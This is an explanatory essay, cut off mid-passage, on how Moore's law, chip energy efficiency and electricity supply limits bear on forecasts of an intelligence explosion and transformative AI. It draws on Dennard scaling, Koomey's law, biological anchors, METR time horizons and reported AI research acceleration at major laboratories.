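# Moore's law, energy costs and the timing of an intelligence explosion

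## Moore's law, the intelligence explosion and the energy question

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the switches a chip uses to calculate, so people have long used the law as shorthand for the growth of computing power. Since at least the 1990s, forecasters have extrapolated that growth to estimate when machines will match or surpass human intelligence. These forecasts have to change if electricity becomes much more expensive or if developers cannot get enough of it, and the size of the change depends largely on which of the two happens.

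### Moore's claim and its later versions

Moore's law began as a claim about manufacturing costs. Gordon Moore made it while directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) pointed out that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each component gets cheaper. Past a certain point, though, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Each generation of manufacturing therefore has a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for this to stop for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

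In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, analysed what had driven the trend. He found that the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area since 1959, and that finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together those gains explain a 640-fold increase. Annual doubling implied an increase of about 65,000-fold, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to clever design that had removed unused space between components. Little of that space remained by 1975. He estimated that clever design could contribute one more factor of four, and concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law*, the chip-printing specialist Chris Mack notes that microprocessors kept to about that pace from the early 1970s until 2015, when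 he was writing.

Moore's method is worth copying, since he asked what was driving the trend and which of those factors would run out. His data were less reliable. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore switched from the chips that were cheapest per component in his 1965 paper to the most complex chips on sale in his 1975 paper, and that in 1975 he counted a 16,384-bit memory chip as having about 64,000 components.

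Other writers then stretched the law much further. By Tuomi's account, they began in the 1980s to describe a doubling of transistors every 18 months. In the early 1990s they applied the 18 months to processing power, and later that decade to the computing power available at a fixed cost. Tuomi argues that the evidence never supported these popular versions. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, agree that Moore never said computing performance doubles every 18 months, but found that personal computers' performance doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009. On their measure, the popular version was roughly right for one important product, though it doesn't follow from transistor counts.

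AI forecasters mostly adopted the version of Moore's law about cost. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil treated integrated circuits as the fifth computing technology, after mechanical, relay, vacuum-tube and transistor machines. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, argued that AI tends to improve as fast as the hardware available to researchers, and predicted that cheap machines would have enough processing power and memory to match the brain in the 2020s. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied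 the risks of advanced AI, however, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and that faster hardware alone would not solve it.

Kurzweil extrapolated price-performance, the computing speed per dollar of hardware. This measure does not include electricity. For about three decades the omission mattered little, because each new generation of chips did far more work for the same power.

### Why smaller transistors used less power, and why that ended

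Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues explained the effect in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974). If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, lower its voltage by the same factor, and raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon to match, the transistor switches κ times faster and uses only 1/κ² as much power. It also takes up 1/κ² of the area, so power per square millimeter stays constant, however many transistors go onto the chip. This rule is now called Dennard scaling. The group built transistors at one-fifth scale, and their measurements closely matched the prediction.

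The energy of a single switching operation falls faster still. It is proportional to CV², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the circuit stores per volt. Shrinking divides C by κ and V² by κ², so the energy falls by a factor of κ³. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of κ for one generation. At that value, a new chip of the same size held twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, and drew no more power than the old one. It therefore did about 2.7 times as much work per unit of energy.

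Voltage did not keep scaling down because transistors leak a little current even when they are off. The leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volt that engineers take off the threshold voltage, the level at which the transistor turns on. Dennard and colleagues noticed in 1974 that this behavior does not scale, but it hardly mattered while thresholds were around 0.8 volts. By the 90-nanometer generation, which reached the market around 2004, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's total power, and engineers largely stopped lowering the voltage. With V constant, the energy per operation falls by a factor of only κ, or 1.4, in each generation instead of 2.7.

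Air cooling removes only about 130 watts from a processor, so chipmakers could not keep making chips that ran hotter. Instead, they placed several less aggressive processors side by side on one chip. According to the National Research Council, the performance of single processors grew by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years and then slowed substantially, partly because of power. Transistor counts kept rising throughout. Because Moore's law in the strict sense continued after Dennard scaling ended, a forecaster cannot infer energy use from transistor counts.

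Energy efficiency, the number of calculations performed per joule or per kilowatt-hour of electricity, needs its own trend. The usual one is Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. For computers from 1946 to 2009, Koomey and colleagues divided the number of calculations each machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period, and at a similar pace in the vacuum-tube era. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey went back to the same data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000, which he linked to the end of Dennard scaling. New figures from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 lay almost exactly on the slower trend.

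Over a decade, doubling every 1.57 years multiplies efficiency by about 80, while doubling every 2.6 years multiplies it by about 14. Koomey adds that most computers sit idle much of the time, and that their efficiency in typical use was improving faster than their efficiency at full load. That faster improvement helps AI less, because developers keep the chips in a training run busy for weeks. The data also stop in 2016 and describe ordinary computers, and the specialized chips that now train AI improve at their own rate.

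### The intelligence explosion and transformative AI

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century (quoted at organism.earth). The term now means rapidly accelerating AI progress that occurs because AI does the work of improving AI.

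The first step of Good's argument is easier to accept than the last, because a machine may be able to improve its successor and still gain less from each round than from the one before. The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is whether these gains shrink, and it illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the reaction grows only if the average number of new neutrons per old one, k, is above 1. By analogy, AI progress fizzles if k is below 1, speeds up gradually if k is slightly above 1, and explodes if k is well above 1.

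How fast a feedback loop runs depends on the time each round takes as well as on the gain per round. The reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If none had been delayed, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. An AI that improves itself by rewriting software could complete a round quickly. If every round needs new chip factories or power stations, each would take years, even with the same gain. Yudkowsky based his explosive scenario on the quick case, in which the AI improves its own software or gets hold of more existing hardware.

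Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. The term describes an effect, whereas "intelligence explosion" describes a way AI progress might happen. Either could come without the other, at least for a while. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson of an economy whose workers are copies of human minds running on computers. Hanson found that this economy might double in size within months, although none of its workers is smarter than a person. Conversely, an intelligence explosion could begin inside a single company before most of the economy had changed. The two may need very different amounts of electricity, because AI that does a large share of the world's work has to run throughout the economy, while AI research might fit into a few data centers.

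By December 2026 AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. It was less clear whether this was already speeding up AI progress. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. But in an interview that The News International published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

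### A higher price and a shortage of power

"Rising energy costs" can mean that energy is becoming more expensive or that power is becoming harder to obtain. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts or, for large data centers, gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). Energy is the amount it uses over time, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kWh. Its owner pays mainly for the energy, but cannot switch the machines on unless enough power is available at the site at that time.

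At 6 cents per kWh, that data center's electricity costs about $526 million a year, and at 12 cents about $1.05 billion. The owner also has to pay for chips, buildings and staff. If electricity makes up a tenth of the total cost, a share chosen only for illustration, doubling its price raises the cost of computing by 10 percent. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, hardware progress offsets that increase in a little over three months. The delay would be longer if electricity's share were larger or hardware progress were slower, but it would reach many years only under fairly extreme assumptions.

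Now suppose the price stays at 6 cents but the developer can get only half a gigawatt. With the same chips, that means half the computing, whatever the budget. The developer can switch to more efficient chips, but at the 2.6-year doubling time that Koomey found after 2000, it would take 2.6 years to reach the computing originally planned, and by then the developer would normally be planning for more. The alternative is to wait for new supply. Power stations and transmission lines take a long time to plan and build, and a four-year wait for a connection can delay a project by up to four years.

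In practice, price and availability affect each other. A shortage pushes up prices, and a developer willing to pay far more than other customers can often get power sooner by outbidding them, moving to another site or installing generators. Developers can also spread the work over several places or run the training for longer. The four years are therefore an upper limit for that project, and money can shorten the wait somewhat, but no amount of money can deliver a transmission line next month. Chip designers met a similar limit in the 2000s, when no budget made it practical to air-cool a processor far above 130 watts. They got around it only partly, by changing the design.

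To estimate how Moore's law and energy costs affect the timing, a forecaster first has to choose a milestone, because an intelligence explosion and transformative AI may need different amounts of computing. The next step is to estimate how much computing that milestone needs. Dividing that by energy efficiency gives the energy required, and dividing the energy by the time available gives the power. The forecaster then checks whether developers can afford that energy at the expected price, and whether anyone can supply that much power by the date in question. If either is not possible, the milestone is delayed until the remaining sources of growth make up the shortfall in computing. Finally, the forecaster has to allow for feedback, because AI that helps to improve AI may find ways to reach the milestone with less computing, or design chips that do more with each joule. Either would lower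 the energy required, so the forecaster would have to repeat the calculation.

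## Choosing the milestone and estimating the computing it needs

A forecast date for advanced AI means little unless the forecaster specifies the milestone. In October 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin described the company as starting on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps to build its successors. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, placed it "pretty far from the end state", Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reported. Both statements can be true, because Brin was referring to the start of the process and Pichai to its end. Which of these a forecaster chooses as the milestone can move the forecast by years, and determines whose electricity supply matters and when.

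### Three milestones

AI that automates AI research is probably the nearest of the usual milestones, because it only has to do the work of the research staff at a few companies, and most of that work happens on computers. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, splits the milestone in two. The first part is an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second is an automated AI researcher. OpenAI believes it reached the first goal by September 2026 and aims to reach the second by March 2028.

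AI that matches people at most work has to handle a much wider range of tasks, including some that nobody has turned into a test. *AI in 2030*, written in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, argues that growth in computing cannot show when AI will be able to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. Existing tests may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and nobody knows how much more computing those tasks need or whether they also need new methods.

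The most demanding milestone is AI that speeds up economic growth severalfold. An OECD projection that Epoch AI used in a 2023 forecasting model has world output growing by 1.9 percent a year, which doubles it in about 37 years. At 10 percent a year, output would double in just over seven years. For growth that fast, companies have to use AI throughout the economy, and some of that work takes time however capable the AI is. For example, Epoch AI points out that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development. The economy could therefore reach this milestone years after AI has the necessary abilities.

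### Forecasts from the brain's computing

The older way to estimate the computing requirement is to estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs. The forecaster then finds the year in which a computer of that speed becomes affordable and treats that year as the date of human-level AI.

Moravec did the first two steps in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much computing the retina does, because researchers understand it better than the rest of the brain, and extrapolated to 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second for the whole brain. If the trend continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers did pass 10¹³ before 2010 without human-level AI following, but Moravec may not have predicted that it would. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) gives 2010 as Moravec's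 date for human-level AI, but the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the book seems to point to some time between 2010 and 2030. Another reply cites a passage about human equivalence in 40 years, which would mean 2028. On those readings, the forecast could still prove right, and it looks considerably more plausible than it did in 2010.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that in 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations over the life of the chip. If the chip lasts three years, $1,000 buys roughly 4 × 10¹² operations per second, about a five-thousandth of what Kurzweil expected. The shortfall mattered less than its size suggests, because AI developers were spending far more than $1,000 on computing. Epoch AI put the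 cost of the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million. Forecasts of AI's arrival based only on price-performance leave out how much developers spend.

The estimate of the brain's computing power is also very uncertain. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) starts from estimates between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations per second, for which the hardware would have cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour at 2015 prices. The essay assumes that organizations would wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. For the highest estimate, the price would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to reach $100,000. At up to 12 years for each factor of ten, that could take until 2063. Estimates near the middle of the range give roughly the year the essay was written, and the lowest gives a date more than ten years earlier.

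Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how much computing it takes to run a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much it would take to train a neural network to match one. Her report bases this on how large the network would have to be and how many examples it would need to learn from. It then projects when somebody could afford that much computing, given cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called "biological anchors". The one based on the computing a brain does while a person grows up leads to early dates, and the one based on the computing that went into evolving the brain leads to late ones. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, with a wide range on both sides.

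It is too early to judge that forecast. Cotra has since moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and in November 2026 she wrote that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her remark makes 2050 look late but does not refute that date, because faster AI research is a different milestone from an economic transformation.

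### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is unsound, and he illustrates this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everybody knows that brains and computers use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computing in very different ways, and that comparing their operations per second sounds more reasonable only because people know less about this difference. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AI takes at each level of knowledge. Moore's law helps predict only the available computing.

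Cotra's model does allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Yudkowsky tests this assumption against the past. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher with 2006 methods could have reproduced any AI system of 2021 by using 50 times as much computing. He finds this absurd, because the earlier methods could not do what the later ones did at anything like that scale. He adds that developers look for the route to a result that needs the least computing, so an estimate based on one particular route, such as training a brain-sized network with 2020 methods, will probably be too high. If he is right, biological anchors are more useful as an upper limit than as a central estimate.

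Carl Shulman, another researcher in AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware in a reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that the computing available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, so on plausible assumptions hardware explains more of the progress.

Chess provides some evidence for both of them. Christiano reported tests that compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program, Stockfish 8. With modern algorithms, a competitor could have won in 1995 on about a fiftieth of the computing that Fritz used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so by that measure hardware contributed more. But if the target is the playing strength of 2015, algorithms contributed more, because the old program can hardly reach that level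 with any amount of computing. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the level of performance chosen, and a forecaster should be wary of applying one rate across a long stretch of improvement.

### Effective compute

Forecasters still need some way to combine hardware and algorithms, and the usual one is effective compute, physical computing multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's 2023 model uses it in a simple form. The milestone arrives in the first year t in which

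A(t) × I(t) × F(t) > T

where I is the money spent on the largest training run, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A is the gain from better algorithms, and T is the requirement. For 2023, $61 million times 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar comes to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For A, Epoch AI started from a study of image-recognition models, in which algorithms improved 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year. The 80 percent interval ran from about 1.8-fold to 6-fold a year, a gap that compounds into a large difference within a few years. Because the rate is old and comes from a different kind of AI, Epoch AI adjusted it based on a poll of its staff.

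The requirement T does not come from the brain. Epoch AI took it from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs:

L = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of text it trains on. As N and D grow, L approaches E, the error that remains however large the model gets, and a judge has to read more of the model's writing to tell it from an expert's. Epoch AI set the requirement at the amount of computing needed before a judge has to read something like a whole scientific paper. This requirement is roughly an upper limit, because AI might do science well without writing like a scientist.

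The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 57 percent chance of arrival by 2030 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after 2084. Epoch AI warned readers not to take these figures as its overall views. Still, the model resembles Cotra's and came only three years later, yet its median is two decades earlier.

### Time horizons and capability indexes

By 2026 many forecasters had stopped trying to work out the requirement in advance. They follow what AI systems can do and extrapolate that.

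METR introduced one such measure in 2025. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do each one. They then have an AI attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks take people longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. That year, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

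Suppose an AI has a time horizon of eight hours and the forecaster chooses a month of work, about 167 hours, as the milestone. The horizon has to double 4.4 times, which takes about two and a half years at seven months per doubling, or about a year and a half at four months. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate how much computing this needs, but the trend includes whatever growth in computing occurred while METR measured it. If a power shortage slowed that growth, the horizon would probably double more slowly, and the forecaster couldn't tell how much more slowly from the curve alone.

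Success also varies between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that, on the company's own researchers' tasks, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of the time at launching them. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. For real research work at OpenAI, the task length at which agents succeed half the time was therefore still somewhere around two to four hours in October.

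A capability index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so the score can keep rising after models have solved the easier tests. The index is good for showing whether progress is speeding up but less useful for dating a milestone, because no particular score means that AI can run a research laboratory or double the growth rate.

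### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 looking at internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the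 acceleration.

Another of METR's findings may matter more for a forecast that depends on energy. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This suggests that the pace of progress can double without faster growth in compute, but it doesn't prove that progress can continue without any growth, because training compute was still growing.

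One reason for caution is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP reported two further doubts that METR raised: the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

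Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave much higher figures, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and found that such answers provided little evidence, partly because people judge their own productivity badly. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, research as a whole could speed up much less. If half of research time gets no shorter, because people are waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try, then doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole only about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI also expects this kind of limit, and says computing may become a more important one as AI takes over other work.

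Google DeepMind found much less acceleration in October 2026, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) on the Russian site iXBT. The laboratory's own index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data fit both a modest speed-up and none. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to correct or guide about 88 percent of the changes. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing and investment.

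At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, credited AI with the laboratory's recent gains. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reported that Google had by then released three more Gemini models since Argon, so the October figures may have been out of date. But an executive's explanation of his company's success is weaker evidence than an index. A forecaster could reasonably assume that AI was speeding up progress at the leading laboratories by a factor of 1.3 to 2 in late 2026, but should also try values outside that range.

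### When the power supply after 2030 matters

A worked example shows how much the timing depends on the milestone. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, as in the 2023 model, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that automating AI research takes 100 times the effective compute of the largest training run at the end of 2026, and that matching people at most work takes a million times that run's effective compute. If the trend continues, the research milestone would arrive in late 2028 and the work milestone in the autumn of 2032.

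If developers cannot get any more power after 2030, and physical computing therefore stops growing at the end of that year, the date of the research milestone does not change. A forecast of that milestone alone can ignore power stations due to open in the 2030s. For the work milestone, effective compute will have grown about 16,000-fold by the end of 2030 and must grow about 60-fold more. Algorithmic progress alone, at 2.5-fold a year, would take until the middle of 2035 to supply that growth, a delay of nearly three years. This estimate is pessimistic because more efficient chips would continue to add some computing with the same power. However, algorithmic progress might also slow if researchers had less computing for experiments.

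The result also depends on the speed of AI research. If AI raised algorithmic progress at the start of 2027 from 2.5-fold to 6.25-fold a year (twice the rate in orders of magnitude), the work milestone would arrive in early 2031, and the same power limit would delay it by about six weeks.

All of this concerns training, but the growth milestone also depends on power for running AI. A power shortage in the 2030s could therefore delay the milestone even if developers had finished training the necessary models years earlier.

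## Extrapolating computing power and its use of electricity

Part of the growth in computing comes from more efficient chips, and would continue even if no new power stations opened. The rest comes from running more chips at once, which takes more power. Forecasters have to separate the two to estimate how an electricity shortage would affect growth.

### Better chips and more chips

Growth in a data center's computing speed is usually split into growth in the number of chips and growth in the speed of each chip. Computing speed is the product of the two, so their yearly growth factors multiply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. In its fitted trends, computing speed grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip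 both grew 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed about equally.

Counting chips hides some of the electricity, however, because newer chips also draw more power. In the same data, the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year, while their speed per watt grew only 1.34-fold. A chip that becomes 1.6 times as fast but only 1.34 times as efficient needs about 1.2 times as much power. For an energy forecast it is better to write

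computing speed = power × computing speed per watt

and compare the logarithms of the growth factors, since factors multiply but logarithms add. By this measure, about 70 percent of the growth came from more power and 30 percent from better efficiency. (Pilz and colleagues fitted each trend separately, which is why 2.0 times 1.34 comes to 2.7 and not 2.5.)

The same growth can also be split into growth in hardware spending and growth in price-performance. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that energy efficiency and price-performance have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of AI chips has needed roughly the same power from one generation to the next. A developer that doubles its chip budget therefore needs about twice as much power for the new chips. More efficient chips have not reduced AI's use of electricity, because spending on chips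 has grown much faster than efficiency.

### Current growth rates

Most of the current figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales and tracks data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (data-center chips from 2022) that would have the same peak speed. The rates below come from its *Trends in AI* (2026), *AI energy use* and *Data Insights*.

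| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5-fold | 5 months | since 2020 |
| Computing speed at the largest single site | 3.3-fold | 7 months | August 2024 to May 2026 |
| Power capacity at the largest single site | 2.3-fold | 10 months | since mid-2024 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 9 months | one year, reported in November 2026 |
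| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | about 1.4-fold | about 2 years | long-run trend |

Training compute has grown faster than the largest site, partly because developers also train for longer. Lengthening a run from three months to a year quadruples its compute, but runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because developers would then wait years for each model. Developers could also move computing from experiments to the final training run. In *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), Ostrovsky reports that the final run took less than a quarter of research computing at each of the three developers for which there are estimates. Moving the rest would give a large one-time gain, but developers would lose the experiments that produce better algorithms.

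Total capacity depends on how many chips manufacturers can make. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, the electrical power needed grows about 1.9-fold a year.

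Price-performance improves in spurts. According to Epoch AI, it rose only about 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average growth of 49 percent a year has a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The trend since the early 2010s is slower, with price-performance doubling about every 2.5 years. A forecaster who extrapolates from a single chip generation can easily be wrong by a factor of two within a few years.

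The energy-efficiency figures are slightly inconsistent. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave a growth rate of 40 percent a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but that doubling time implies growth of only 29 percent a year. At 40 percent, efficiency would double about every two years, which is the doubling time given in Epoch AI's earlier *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Actual chips improve at annual rates between 29 and 40 percent or slightly below. Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as its A100 from 2020, an improvement of 32 percent a year.

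The blog post *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (gu-log, 2026) relays figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Computing per watt rose 47 percent from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell, and another 83 percent from Blackwell to Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026. In total, it grew by a factor of 2.7 over four years, or 28 percent a year. The second increase was much larger than the first, so there is no sign in these figures that efficiency gains are slowing.

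Some reported gains are much larger. Axios reports that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times the performance per watt of Hopper, and that Rubin should deliver up to 10 times that of Blackwell. Gains that large cannot come from more efficient arithmetic alone. They probably describe favorable tasks, where faster memory, better software and lower precision all help. The International Energy Agency, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also reports that the energy efficiency of individual AI tasks is improving at an unprecedented rate.

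Such improvements matter for running AI. Epoch AI found that in one year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But part of the gain comes from better models and software. A forecaster who already counts those as algorithmic progress would count them twice by including the energy saved per task in the hardware trend.

### Computing growth with frozen power

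The records for single sites show what a power limit would do. If computing speed doubles every 7 months, it grows by 2^(12/7), or 3.28-fold, a year. If power doubles every 10 months, it grows by 2^(12/10), or 2.30-fold. Dividing the first number by the second gives the growth in computing per watt:

3.28 / 2.30 = 1.43

Computing speed doubles 1.71 times a year and power use doubles 1.20 times. Increased power use accounts for 70 percent of the growth in speed, the same share as in the older data from Pilz and colleagues. The remaining 0.51 doublings a year come from better efficiency. If power use stopped growing, computing speed would double about every 23 months, close to the pace of Moore's law.

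After five years, the largest site would have 380 times its initial computing power if the current trend continued, but only six times if its electricity use stayed constant.

These figures are approximate, because the two records cover slightly different periods and come from different sites. The computing record runs from August 2024 to May 2026, while Epoch AI published the power record in September 2026. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had the most power in November, about 1,037 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had the most computing, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with 946 MW.

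A more serious problem is that the records of computing speed and power are not independent. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates computing speed by multiplying power by the efficiency of the chips the owner probably uses. Dividing by power then largely recovers the assumed efficiency. When Epoch AI varied the data at random within its likely errors, the growth in computing speed ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. If power grew 2.3-fold a year, the low end would imply no gain in efficiency. The ratio is probably less uncertain than this range suggests, because an error in a site's power shifts both records in the same direction, but the second digit of 1.43 is still unreliable.

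Plans for future sites imply a similar rate of improvement. Colossus 2 uses about 630 watts for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents and 1,632 MW of power by January 2028, or about 440 watts for each H100-equivalent. That is an improvement of about 36 percent a year, though it rests on the same kind of estimate. Across all the sources, efficiency improves by roughly 30 to 40 percent a year, so the amount of computing a fixed power supply can support doubles every two to three years.

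This assumes that owners keep replacing their chips. When a site's power more than doubles every year, over half of its chips are less than a year old because the site keeps adding new ones. Under a power limit, a new chip can go in only when an old one comes out. Leading chips have typically been used to train the largest models until about four years after their release. If owners kept every chip that long, the average chip would be two years old instead of about one. The site would lose roughly a year of efficiency progress once, and its computing power would then grow at the normal rate again. Owners could avoid this loss by scrapping chips earlier, but that would be expensive.

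They could also waste less power outside the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips use only about 40 percent of an AI data center's power. The rest goes to cooling, networking, power conversion and other parts of the servers. Raising the chips' share to 50 percent would provide a quarter more computing from the same supply, equal to seven or eight months of efficiency progress.

Efficiency gains shorten the delay caused by a power limit. In the earlier example, a limit starting at the end of 2030 delayed AI that matches people at most work by nearly three years. If efficiency keeps improving 1.43-fold a year, the delay falls to about a year and a half.

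### How much more efficient chips can become

That calculation needs efficiency to keep improving into the 2030s. Physics does set a limit. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

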